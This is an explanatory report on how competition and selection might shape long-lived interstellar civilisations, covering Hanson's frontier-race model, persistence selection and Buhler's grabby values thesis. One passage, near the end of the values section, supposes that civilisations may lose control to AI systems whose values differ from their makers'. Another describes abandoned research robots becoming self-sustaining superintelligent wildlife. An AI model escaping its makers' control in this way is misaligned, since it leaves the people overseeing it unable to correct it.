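# Competition for resources and self-defence as selective pressures on long-run intelligent civilisations

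## The question and where it came from

The study of how civilisations evolve in the long run draws on astronomy, economics and philosophy. It concerns what would happen to intelligent life, or to machines descended from it, if it spread to many stars and lasted for millions or billions of years. Such a civilisation might not be free to use its resources however it liked. If there are many civilisations, and they differ but want the same matter and energy, competition may determine much of what the survivors are like, as it does among plants.

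The central idea, selection pressure, comes from biology. A selection pressure is a circumstance in which entities with some heritable trait leave more successors, or last longer, than entities without it. In selection by reproduction, a trait spreads because its bearers multiply faster, while in selection by persistence, it survives because rivals or accidents destroy its bearers less often. The two processes can favour opposite traits, and some disagreements among writers on the subject arise because they had different processes in mind.

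Nobody has observed a civilisation other than the human one, so there are no data like those biologists work with. The arguments rest on physics, mathematical models, and analogies with organisms, firms and states. The physics is fairly secure, but the models and analogies deserve much less confidence.

### Dividing the budget

Suppose a civilisation has a finite supply of matter and energy. It can use this supply for expansion, which means taking territory or resources that nobody yet holds, or for boundary defence, which means keeping rivals from taking or destroying what it already has. It can also use it for exploration, through travel, research or experiment, or for whatever it values for its own sake, such as music, worship or a large number of contented citizens. These uses can overlap (a telescope used to watch for enemies can also be used for astronomy), but more of one generally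 means less of another.

The question is which division of that budget selection would favour in the long run. The pessimistic answer is that civilisations which put most of their resources into defending their borders and surviving would outlast or displace the curious ones, until nearly all the intelligence in existence belonged to these defensive civilisations.

The literature often conflates expansion with exploration, though either can happen without the other. A farmer who ploughs another hundred acres of the same soil expands but learns almost nothing, while a physicist may explore a great deal without leaving the building. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, write that a species could "explore" the galactic disk in 50 million to a billion years, but the work they cite modelled colonisation under population pressure. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating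 Probes in the Solar System* (2025) distinguishes the two more carefully. It describes settlement as following growing populations towards habitable worlds, and a probe programme as searching everywhere and stopping only when it lacks raw material. Even a probe programme involves some expansion, since a probe that mines an asteroid to copy itself takes resources that nobody held.

The difference between expansion and exploration matters because selection could favour one while suppressing the other. A lineage that claimed stars as fast as possible with a design it never changed would be expanding but hardly exploring.

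### Distances, speeds and limits

Nothing travels faster than light, and the distances between stars are large even at that speed. In *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), Newman and Sagan took the mean separation between stars in the Milky Way to be one parsec, or 3.26 light years. The Voyager and Pioneer spacecraft move at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), Wright, Mullan and colleagues estimated that they would need roughly 100,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest stars. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship moving at a tenth of light speed would cross it in a million years. Vidal and colleagues note that the Earth has existed long enough for 4,500 such crossings.

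Most schemes for covering the Galaxy rely on self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find at their destination and send those copies on to other stars to do the same. If each probe produced just two successors, 38 rounds of copying would yield more probes than there are stars in the Galaxy, which Newman and Sagan put at 250 billion. The number of probes would soon stop being an obstacle, but distance would remain one. A single civilisation that launched such a programme would be enough to cover the Galaxy.

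Expanding into space would only postpone scarcity, and by much less than the size of the universe suggests. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that even settlers moving outward at light speed would gain resources only polynomially, as a fixed power of the time elapsed, while an unchecked population grows exponentially and so eventually outgrows them. Newman and Sagan, using a calculation by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, estimated that with 2% annual growth and colonisation at light speed, every habitable planet within reach would be as crowded as the Earth in about 500 years.

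Astronomers rank civilisations by the power they use, on a scale that Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A type I civilisation uses all the energy available to its planet, type II the output of its star, and type III the output of its galaxy. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts these at about 2×10¹⁷, 4×10²⁶ and 4×10³⁷ watts. Humanity currently uses about 1.2×10¹³ watts.

Beyond the galaxy, distance and the expansion of space limit how far a civilisation can reach. Galaxies typically lie millions of light years apart, and the space between those not bound together by gravity is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord calculates that a signal leaving the Earth today could eventually reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. That region holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can currently observe. In roughly 150 billion years,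 it will have shrunk to the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies bound to it.

These limits depend on the acceleration continuing, because such a horizon exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025). Whether it will continue is unsettled. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports evidence that the rate of expansion is slowing, and Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes a 20-year galaxy survey whose final results do not quite fit the leading theory. A few months earlier, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) had reported the opposite conclusion about the acceleration. If the acceleration stopped for good, there would be no fixed limit on which galaxies a traveller could reach, though rivals within one galaxy would meet either way.

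Ord calculates that the reachable region loses about three galaxies for every year a civilisation delays expansion, or one part in five billion. Waiting ten million years would lose 0.2% of the total. A civilisation without competitors could therefore spend its first ten million years on research and still reach more galaxies overall if that made its ships even slightly faster. The shrinking of the reachable region gives it almost no reason to hurry, but the presence of a competitor might.

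### Civilisations that weed themselves out

The selection argument grew out of the question of why no extraterrestrials are here. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that, since a spacefaring species could fill the Galaxy quickly and none is here, there are probably no others. Newman and Sagan wrote their 1978 paper largely as a reply, and in it they made an early attempt to apply natural selection to the question. They considered a society that has abolished ageing. Interstellar flight is more dangerous than staying at home, so if a taste for risk is heritable, the adventurous would die off, leaving the cautious. The result might be a civilisation with "a profound commitment to stasis" and no wish to colonise anything.

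This is a pure form of selection by persistence, and Newman and Sagan state that it requires the cautious and the bold to reproduce at the same rate. They might do so on a full planet. But settlers who reach an empty world have room for descendants that the people at home lack, so selection by reproduction then starts to work against those who stay home.

By 1983 the two had a broader version, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). They argued that societies given to territoriality and violence do not survive long once they have invented weapons able to destroy them. In the societies that survive, practically every state and individual must have learned to live with others in mutual respect, since one exception with such a weapon is enough to destroy a society. Colonising a large part of the Galaxy takes a very long time, so the only societies that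 last long enough to do it are those "least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism".

The astronomer Michael Papagiannis reached a similar conclusion through an economic argument. In a 1984 passage that Hanson also quotes, he argued that the distances between stars confine each civilisation to a finite system, and that those unable to give up their drive for material growth exhaust its resources and perish, while the Galaxy fills with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations* (Papagiannis, 1988) argues that a civilisation can last one to ten million years only with practically zero growth in its use of matter and energy, because resources cannot realistically be shipped between stars.

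Both arguments depend on a filter, which would have to be very reliable. Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for taking an explanation that might fit one alien culture and applying it to all of them, at every stage of their history. Sagan and Newman's argument is less vulnerable to this objection than most because it offers a mechanism rather than just asserting that aliens are peaceful. But the mechanism works best while a civilisation lives on one planet. A war that would destroy such a civilisation would not destroy one with ten thousand scattered settlements, so a lineage that survived the filter early and became aggressive later would face no comparable penalty. Papagiannis's argument fails even sooner if colonists can move to the resources instead of transporting them.

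How often peaceful civilisations would meet aggressive ones also matters. Newman and Sagan estimated the chance that two expanding civilisations come into contact, and found that it rises with the fourth power of their average lifetime. The radius of an empire grows in proportion to the time it has been spreading, so its volume grows as the cube of that time, and the number of civilisations alive at once is also proportional to how long they last. If contact becomes normal at a lifetime of ten million years, then at 100,000 years only one civilisation in a hundred million would be in contact with another, and with a million in the Galaxy there would be none. Civilisations that outgrew warfare by that age would therefore never fight an interstellar war. But this report concerns much longer spans, and by the same formula, contact would no longer be rare for civilisations that last a hundred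 million years.

Some researchers still expect advanced civilisations to be peaceful. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) treats hostility as a rare statistical anomaly, arguing that civilisations around different stars share no resources worth fighting over. Yet it also accepts that runaway expansion would select for species better at expanding, and would leave the planet that began it unable to compete. It argues that any civilisation would foresee this and devise some cooperative arrangement first. Perhaps most would, but *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that advanced civilisations need not share values, and that a single old one willing to expand could seed a large region over millions of years. This means that foresight among the majority cannot by itself prevent selection for expansion,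 though it doesn't establish whether the expanding civilisation would be violent.

### Moravec's shrinking frontier

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, instead took expansion for granted and asked what follows it. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes organisations of intelligent robots spreading through space and converting what they occupy into computing machinery. As they grow, a shrinking share of their territory is frontier, the moving outer edge beyond which resources are unclaimed. Success then depends on making better use of matter and space that somebody already owns.

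Geometry supports Moravec's view, because the frontier's share of a settled region shrinks as the region grows. If the region is a ball with a frontier zone ten light years deep, the frontier is about 3% of the volume at a radius of 1,000 light years and 0.3% at 10,000. In a flat disc like the Milky Way's, the share is a little smaller and falls at the same rate. Newman and Sagan had noticed something similar. In their model, only a thin outer layer sends out colonists, while the full interior worlds spend nearly everything on upkeep. Moravec expected competition in this interior, which they had treated as quiet.

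Moravec imagined that competition as a market. His machines trade discoveries and services for memory and computing time, and those that produce too little to cover what they use shrink, vanish or merge with others. Exploration does rather well, because some machines live by solving physics and engineering problems whose answers let the others build better hardware. Boundary defence barely appears, and Moravec explained why in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in Elon University's database of predictions. He pictured a bankrupt company abandoning its research robots in space, where they turn into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and compete for materials and sunlight. He thought they would seldom fight, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces".

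That argument has some force against starting fights, but given the third entity, it is a poor reason to leave one's own borders unguarded. Moravec's market also assumes that owners keep their property until they choose to sell it. On Earth, publicly funded courts and police protect property. If nobody did so between the stars, each of his traders would have to put the missing cost of defence back into its budget.

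Later writers were less optimistic about where competition leads. Hanson argued that selection could come to determine how colonists at the frontier behave, and Bostrom explored, but did not predict, a future in which unguided evolution eliminates everything people care about. Neither wrote specifically about the garrison. In Hanson's model, each star goes to whoever lands first. The model leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend a star and holds technology fixed, so boundary defence and research play little part in it.

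### What would have to be true

For competition to produce civilisations that spend heavily on defence and little on finding things out, several conditions have to hold together.

1. Civilisations must vary, pass on their traits and fare differently because of them. A 2008 post on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, presents the contrary view that natural selection will have little to do with a posthuman future.
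2. Expansion must fill the available territory, so that rivals end up with common borders. Olson, in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016), shows how two expanding domains would each stop at a boundary with the other, but that takes at least two, close enough together in space and time.
3. Taking what a neighbour holds must be worth the cost of the attempt, or at least look that way to the neighbour.
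4. Defence must work, and it must be expensive. If a small outlay made a border safe, most of the budget would stay free for other things. If no outlay could, spending more would buy nothing.
5. Guarding a territory must be a better route to survival than hiding, scattering or moving away.
6. Exploration must fail to pay for itself in security. A civilisation whose research yields better weapons, or earlier warning of an attack, may be safer than one that put the same resources into walls.
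7. The pressure must reach minds as well as budgets. A civilisation might arm itself for a billion years and still want the things it wanted at the start.
8. Nothing must end the competition. Treaties might, and so might what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

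## When natural selection can act on civilisations

Biologists usually state the requirements for natural selection as the geneticist Richard Lewontin did in 1970, and *Darwinizing Gaia* (Doolittle, 2025) starts from his version. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that made the parents successful. The individuals don't need genes or bodies. A population of settled star systems would qualify if some devoted more of their resources to expansion than others, if they founded more colonies as a result, and if those colonies also devoted more to expansion.

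Meeting these requirements guarantees only that selection has some effect. The size of that effect depends on how large the advantage is and how many generations it accumulates over.

### Small advantages over many generations

Suppose that settled systems come in two types, and that for every successor an ordinary system leaves, a system of the favoured type leaves 1 + s. If the favoured type's share of the total is p, then one generation later its share is p(1 + s)/(1 + sp), and the ordinary type's is (1 − p)/(1 + sp). *Population Genetics Course*, a set of lecture notes, gets rid of the awkward denominators by dividing one share by the other. The ratio of the two types turns out to grow by a factor of 1 + s every generation, so after n generations:

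pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = (p₀/(1 − p₀)) × (1 + s)ⁿ

If a type has a 1% advantage per generation (s = 0.01) and starts with 1% of the total, it has 1.1% after 10 generations, only 2.7% after 100, and 99.5% after 1,000. *One-Locus Selection Models* works through the same example for a gene and gives 924 generations for the rise from 1% to 99%.

The algebra is exact, but it assumes a large population and a constant advantage. Chance matters much more when a trait is rare. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in the 1920s that a single individual with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of founding a lasting lineage, so a lone colony with a 1% advantage would fail about 98 times out of 100. If there are only a few civilisations, luck could easily outweigh small differences between them.

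### How many generations there would be

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Robin Hanson imagines colonists a million years from now hopping from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. An evolutionary analysis of them would be reasonable, he writes, given enough generations, enough variation and enough stability of personalities (strategies, goals and other behavioural tendencies) across generations. He also assumes that no central power keeps the colonists alike. He gives at least a 5% chance that his whole set of assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

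Hanson doesn't quantify "enough", but the two-type formula gives a rough idea. The number of generations needed to cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light years depends on how far each ship travels before its passengers stop and build more ships. The table shows how a type's share changes during the crossing if it starts at 1% and has a 1% advantage per generation.

| Length of each hop | Generations to cross the Galaxy | Final share of the favoured type |
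|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 10,000 | almost 100% |
| 100 light years | 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 light years | 100 | 2.7% |
| 10,000 light years | 10 | 1.1% |

Short trips would leave plenty of time for selection. A self-replicating probe Robert Freitas designed in 1980 would take about 500 years to copy itself. If it travelled ten light years at a tenth of light speed between stops, each generation would last 600 years, and 10,000 generations would take six million years.

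Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, designed an expansion that reaches nearly every star in two or three generations of probes. Their civilisation takes Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and uses the power to launch probes directly at every galaxy within range. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and at 99% about four billion. Each arriving probe builds another swarm and launches probes towards all the stars in its new galaxy almost simultaneously, so few generations are needed. To rise from 1% to half of the total in three generations, a type of probe would have to leave 4.6 times as many successors as its rivals in each generation.

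An advantage of that size is plausible in this design, though. A civilisation that launches its probes could leave billions of successors, while one that decides against it leaves none, so a single generation is enough for selection to favour launching. There are too few generations, however, for gradual refinement, in which each small improvement builds on the last.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, also contrasts Hanson's many short hops with the few long hops of his own earlier design. He adds that the earlier design did not aim for the greatest possible speed, so competition might push colonists towards a different strategy, such as stopping on the way and accelerating again. This would extend a probe's reach because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. At half the speed of light, stopping once every billion years would extend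 the reach by 86%. Stopping constantly would extend it by only 90%, so there is little reason to stop more often. Even ten billion years of intergalactic travel might therefore involve only about ten generations.

However, counting hops measures only the generations at the frontier. Settlers have to repair and replace their machines, and perhaps their governments, for as long as they stay at a star. If they rebuilt everything once every thousand years, they would go through a million generations in a billion years. So even if long-range probes prevented selection from shaping the wave of expansion, selection could still shape the period afterwards, which matters most for boundary defence.

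### Selection without offspring

Selection by reproduction favours expansion as long as there is unclaimed territory. Once that runs out, a lineage can gain territory only if others lose it. Selection by persistence can then take over, and it can act even on civilisations that never reproduce.

Doolittle, a biologist who spent years criticising the idea that the Earth's biosphere evolved as a unit, now defends a version of it on these grounds. He suggests adding differences in persistence to Lewontin's requirements and treating an entity's resemblance to its earlier self as a kind of inheritance. His main example is the clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. A clade can't have offspring, since any descendants already belong to it, but it can outlast other clades. All known life belongs to one that began with a single ancestral cell, and Doolittle thinks it probably outlasted its early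 competitors for reasons other than luck, such as its members' ability to exchange genes and eat one another.

The two-type formula also describes this process if 1 + s is the ratio of survival rates and n is the number of time periods. For example, a million well-guarded civilisations might each face a 1% risk of destruction every million years, while a million lightly guarded ones face a 2% risk. After a hundred million years, the well-guarded ones would make up about 73% of the survivors. After a billion years, the ratio of their expected numbers would be about 25,000 to one, but only about 43 well-guarded civilisations would be expected to remain. Unless survivors resettle the empty territory, which would count as reproduction, most of the population can be destroyed before selection by persistence is complete.

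Philosophers of biology disagree about how much this process can explain. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* quotes Peter Godfrey-Smith, who called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process", but defends it as properly Darwinian because it explains the survivors' traits by the advantage those traits gave them. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* raises the problem that, without copying and new mutations, selection may only be able to sort the initial variation, which can only shrink. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) consider the bare idea that survivors have whatever helps things survive almost a tautology, but think it becomes a real explanation when the survivors also change over time.

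That change makes an enormous difference. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) illustrates it with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of letters. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to find the right phrase, but keeping each correct letter as it turns up would reduce this to about ten minutes. Having many people try at once doesn't help the random method much, because by Arthur's formula a trillion independent attempts would be expected to crack a lock of only about eight letters.

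Civilisations that arise once, never change, and then either survive or perish are like those independent attempts. Selection could preserve the better-defended ones, but it could not build up an elaborate system of defences step by step unless civilisations kept changing while they lasted.

Civilisations wouldn't necessarily have to be numerous for natural selection to act on them. Arthur argues that a single entity can adapt if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and it doesn't change too fast to keep its gains. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard, is Pando, a quaking aspen that looks like a forest but is one organism covering about 40 hectares. New stems come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones, and stems on poor ground tend to die sooner, so the grove gradually takes a shape that suits the land. A civilisation with a single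 government and a million settlements might change in the same way, if settlements that neglected their defences disappeared and their neighbours replaced them. The analogy is loose, because a government, unlike an aspen, can notice what is happening and intervene.

Simulations also provide some evidence that entities can displace one another without reproducing. In *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) modelled two overlapping nutrient cycles driven by microbes. By-products of the first cycle could trigger an environmental change that suppressed a species the second depended on. The second cycle then vanished, even though selection within each species had favoured the microbes that ran it, and the average amount of the nutrient fell. When the environment responded more slowly relative to the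 microbes, the first cycle did not displace the second. The model is not about civilisations, but it shows that an entity may persist because it disables its competitors, even if this leaves less for everybody.

Selection by persistence would often favour defence, but only if weakly defended civilisations perish. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can fight off invaders with far fewer resources than an invasion requires. The first colonists to arrive can then stay indefinitely, and there is hardly any selection among those who settle. Hanson expects a region's character to depend for a long time on the more or less arbitrary habits of the colonists who chose to stay behind. Since nearly everyone would survive, selection would not favour devoting more resources to defence.

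Threats other than rivals might favour variety within a civilisation. Doolittle describes bacteria in a growth chamber, some of which carry a mutation that makes their offspring grow best at different temperatures. At a constant temperature this is a handicap, because many of the offspring are poorly suited to it. But if the temperature fluctuates, the varied lineage is more likely to outlast the uniform one. A civilisation facing unpredictable dangers might likewise last longer by keeping a variety of institutions than by strengthening its defences.

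### Copying errors and locked-in goals

Selection also needs fairly reliable inheritance. Suppose that each generation a fraction u of the favoured type's colonies abandon the trait, and none of the others adopt it. The trait can then spread only if (1 + s)(1 − u) exceeds 1. With an advantage s of 1%, it fails to spread if more than about one colony in a hundred gives it up per generation. Arthur uses the term "error threshold" for the rate of change above which a lineage loses gains too quickly for selection to accumulate them. If a generation lasted 600 years, a policy on border defence would have to be far more stable than almost anything in human political history.

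Machines could probably copy their data with very few errors. A human child is born with several dozen mutations that neither parent had, but a computer can compare several copies of a file and correct any that disagree. If each of three copies had a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point between checks, the chance that two were wrong there would be about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce it further. A probe could easily carry the extra copies, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that all the data it needs, including its AI and blueprints, would weigh no more than a few grams.

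Faithful storage lets a civilisation preserve its goals as well as its blueprints. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work, would allow an institution to pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The institution would need to start with enough power to resist outside threats. A civilisation might therefore maintain strong defences to preserve its goals, even without any selection for defence.

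Locking in goals stops new ones from arising within a lineage, so selection has less variation to act on there. But it also makes inheritance nearly perfect, which allows selection between lineages to act at full strength. If two civilisations had different permanent goals, and one set of goals made its bearers 1% more successful in every generation, the formula would apply almost exactly. A civilisation that locks in its goals can therefore still lose to a competitor, even though it is protected from changing into something its founders would have hated.

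Variation between lineages depends partly on how many times spacefaring civilisations arise. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. If only one galaxy in a million had produced an expanding civilisation by then, there would be two or three independent origins within that range, but we have seen none arrive. Civilisations with separate origins could hold a wide range of values, since no shared founder would have fixed them, but there may be only a handful of such civilisations.

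Deliberate redesign could produce variation much faster than waiting for useful mutations, as animals must, because colonists can work out in advance which strategy would win. Hanson thinks that, given enough generations, models of optimal behaviour might describe the frontier well even if only one or two colonists put staying at the leading edge above everything else. A civilisation can also redesign itself without changing its goals. One whose founders permanently committed it to making music could still decide, after losing a few stars, to spend half its budget on weapons.

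Culture could also drift even if its records were copied faithfully, because people reading a constitution ten thousand years later might interpret it differently. A colony a thousand light years from its founders would wait two thousand years for an answer to a question. Hanson expects that even in a million years, local beliefs and plans would influence local actions more than distant ones would, because talking to neighbours is so much easier. Distance would tend to make colonies differ, but if their cultures changed faster than the error threshold allows, selection could not build on the differences.

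### The values of the most expansive civilisations

The best-known attempt to apply selection to the values of such civilisations is Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023). "Grabby" is Hanson's word for civilisations that expand and take resources. Buhler argues that some values encourage expansion more than others, so, other things being equal, the civilisations that control the most resources will tend to have the values that most encourage expansion. The thesis is about expansion, and a civilisation that is good at taking empty stars might be bad at defending them against a neighbour.

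Buhler distinguishes selection between civilisations from selection within one, and expects selection within a civilisation to be much stronger because there is more room for it. If a civilisation fixes its values early, before expansive values have had time to win out, only selection between civilisations is left. He suggests that selection within a civilisation could be more intense than it seems, because advanced AI might speed it up and because people today may be unusually free to value almost anything, a freedom their descendants would lose under harder competition.

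Buhler regards the thesis as trivially true but is unsure how much it matters. If civilisations converged on the same moral truths, for example, selection would have little variation to act on. He doubts they would converge, partly because he sees no reason why true moral beliefs should be more competitive than greedy ones. He takes more seriously the objection that agents with very different values have reason to behave the same way. Agents who want happy lives for as many people as possible have a good reason to claim territory before others do and pursue happiness later. Buhler cites Shulman's 2012 argument that such agents would expand nearly as fast as "Locusts", Shulman's term for agents that care only about expanding as quickly as possible. If Shulman is right, selection could determine how civilisations behave while expanding but have little effect on their ultimate values.

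One commenter on the post guessed that selection between civilisations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak, noting that the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat greedier than average. Buhler answered that the race into space has not begun, so its effects could hardly be visible yet. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the thesis without evidence for now. Another commenter, Will Aldred, pointed out that if civilisations often lose control to AI systems that don't share their makers' values, much of the selection that shaped the makers would be undone, and the new values would be closer to random. That would weaken any prediction based on the history of biological life, but it would also give later selection a wider range of values to act on.

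Another commenter thought the answer might depend on how easy it is to build good propulsion. If it is easy, slightly expansive civilisations will travel almost as fast as extremely expansive ones. The volume a civilisation settles grows as the cube of its speed, ignoring cosmic expansion and collisions with neighbours. A civilisation spreading at 80% of light speed would therefore claim eight times the volume of one that started at the same time and spread at 40%. If the speeds were 99% and 95%, the faster civilisation would claim only 13% more.

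## The race for unclaimed territory

While empty territory remains, civilisations can compete simply by reaching it first. In his 1998 paper, Hanson modelled this race mathematically to work out what kind of colonist would end up at the front.

### Life at the leading edge

The model begins with a spacecraft, or "seed", landing at a site rich in resources, such as a star. The seed builds a colony, which grows for a while and then launches its own seeds towards sites farther out. All colonists have the same technology, and each site belongs to whoever lands there first.

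A colony has to decide how long to grow before launching, how far and how fast its seeds should fly, and how tough to make them. Hanson describes these choices with six quantities:

- x is the distance a seed flies between launch and landing.
- T is the length of a generation, from one landing to the next.
- v is the speed of the seed. The flight takes x/v, which leaves the colony T − x/v in which to grow.
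- R(T − x/v) is the amount of resources the colony has when it launches, after paying for its launching facilities.
- C is the cost of launching one more seed, which depends on the seed's speed and its toughness, or "hardness".
- A is the number of seeds that must set out for one, on average, to survive the flight.

The colony can afford R/C seeds, and one in every A survives. The expected number of survivors is therefore:

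G = R(T − x/v) / (C·A)

Each generation carries the lineage a distance x in a time T, so it advances at an average speed of x/T. It can sustain its numbers only if G is at least 1. Hanson argues that, given enough time, the leading edge will consist of the colonists who make x/T as large as possible while keeping G ≥ 1.

His first result is that G at the edge will be exactly 1, meaning that on average only one of the seeds launched from each site survives to found a new colony. If a lineage at the front had two survivors per site, it could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, lose one of them, and still replace itself while pulling ahead of the others. Whichever lineage did this would become the new leading edge, and the process would continue until each site averaged only one survivor.

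For example, suppose a colony can launch a million seeds after growing for 500 years. The seeds fly at a tenth of light speed, and accidents destroy half of those still flying every light year. If they land after 10 light years, about a thousand survive, and the lineage advances 10 light years every 600 years. If they land after 20 light years, only about one survives, but the lineage advances 20 light years every 700 years, which is about 70% faster. The first lineage falls behind even though it founds a thousand times as many colonies per generation, but it may fill many of the sites that the faster one skipped.

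Maximising x/T also determines the best moment to launch, which comes when the colony's growth rate times the time it has spent growing equals the seeds' loss rate per light year times the distance they fly. If the loss rate is constant along the way, colonists should not launch until their growth has begun to slow, because until then they gain more by waiting and sending their seeds farther. Hanson applies this to the Solar System and concludes that colonists with the preferences selection favours would not leave until economic growth, which has historically sped up, starts to slow.

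Hardness is extremely valuable. Suppose a trillion plain seeds must set out for one to survive. If the loss rate is constant, halving it reduces the number needed to its square root, which is a million. It would therefore be worth using up to a million times as many resources on each seed. Halving the loss rate again reduces the number to a thousand. Frontier colonists might therefore put enormous resources into survival even if they had no enemies, because hardness protects seeds against dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns.

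Boundary defence plays no part in these results because the model leaves out differences in how hard sites are to defend. The results therefore can't show whether selection at the frontier would favour defence.

We can't learn much about exploration from Hanson's model either, because technology in it never improves. But Hanson finds that colonists would be infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep pace with the frontier, and he suggests this might matter for a future model that included research. A discovery that a colony could transmit to its descendants at the frontier might be such an investment.

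### Falling behind

Random delays cause many colonists to fall behind the edge, where other colonists have already taken the best sites. Suppose a fraction P of the sites are occupied, and a seed chooses at random among those that look empty. Its chance Q of landing at one that really is empty is given by:

(1 − Q)/Q = εP/(1 − P)

Here ε is the chance that an occupied site looks empty, divided by the chance that an empty one does. If nine sites in ten are occupied, a seed that can't tell occupied sites from empty ones (ε = 1) succeeds 10% of the time, while one that can reduce ε to 0.01 succeeds 92% of the time. Hanson concludes that colonists would put more resources into telling the two apart as empty sites ran out.

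Hanson's 2008 chapter extended this picture by describing how behaviour would change with distance from the edge. Colonists at the very front would probably have little to do with one another. They would spend almost nothing on luxuries and would use up their sites without regard for what happened there after the seeds had left. The main exception is that they might try harder to hide and make their destinations unpredictable if fast, effective long-range weapons existed.

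Conflict would be more common farther back. Latecomers would find poorer sites, some of them heavily defended, and might fight over those that others had only just occupied. They would send out more seeds over shorter distances, and devote more resources to observing, fighting and manoeuvring. To gather those resources, they would stay longer at each site, where they would also put more into defence. Hanson thinks parasites and predators might also appear, living off the other colonists, though he doesn't try to model them.

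Hanson also describes how a group of related colonies could avoid some of these losses by cooperating along a path through space, keeping outsiders away and making sure that no two of their seeds aimed at the same site. Such a "thread" would face competition for sites only along its surface, so the share of its members exposed to outsiders would shrink as it grew longer and thicker. He expects better-performing threads to gradually take over more of the frontier, so selection there could favour cooperation within a group as well as defence against outsiders.

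Far behind the frontier, the outcome depends on whether any colonists stay. Selection at the frontier only weakly disfavours leaving settlers behind, because a lineage could spare a tiny fraction of its resources for this and remain competitive for a long time. If nobody stayed, the region would be almost empty. If only a few did, they could develop their own sites and then resettle abandoned ones nearby, claiming more the earlier they started. The region's eventual mix of inhabitants would therefore depend on which of the original colonists left settlers behind, and how often.

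That mix could last for a long time, because Hanson assumes sites are easy to defend. He accepts that local selection might eventually favour some kinds of settlers over others, but leaves that question aside. His account therefore describes the frontier, which passes through any given place fairly quickly, in more detail than the billions of years afterwards.

*Against the Empire* (2008) agrees that expansion becomes far more expensive once colonists have to take occupied sites by war. But it mainly argues that the race may never start, because interstellar travel will probably always be costly and colonisation on Earth seems on balance to have cost the colonisers more than they gained. This is a reason to doubt that most civilisations would expand, but it is a weaker objection to Hanson's model, which requires only that some colonists try and that they can support themselves from the sites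 they reach.

### How much would the race burn?

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire passing through a common forest. The fire consumes the kindling, which stands for resources that support rapid growth, and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Racing colonists would not take on a project such as collecting most of a star's light if its benefits took too long to arrive. Those who fell behind would use whatever they could to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation.

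A second, slower wave of colonists might then use what the first had left. Hanson notes that if the second wave set out from the same place at much less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover less than half the volume. That could still be a vast region, settled by people with very different preferences from those at the front.

*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) simulates several strategies for colonising space, treating a civilisation's relationship with its planet like that of a parasite with its host. Civilisations that used their planets more sustainably spread much more slowly between the stars, if they spread at all. This suggests that restraint is a disadvantage in the race for territory, but the simulation is highly simplified, and its restrained civilisations hold back from the beginning. A civilisation might avoid the disadvantage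 by expanding as fast as its rivals at first and restraining itself later.

That is the core of Carl Shulman's reply to Hanson. Shulman imagined Locusts, who care only about expansion, setting out at about the same time as a neighbouring civilisation, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with people leading happy lives. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating happy people. Until then, their probes need to carry only an instruction to create happy people later, or to obey later orders.

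A probe must already carry a lot of data for navigation and manufacturing, so the instruction might increase its storage needs by only one part in a billion. The storage might also be a tiny part of the probe. Shulman therefore supposed that the instruction would slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, or about four days at nearly the speed of light. Random differences in the distances between stars, or in the damage from dust, would matter far more.

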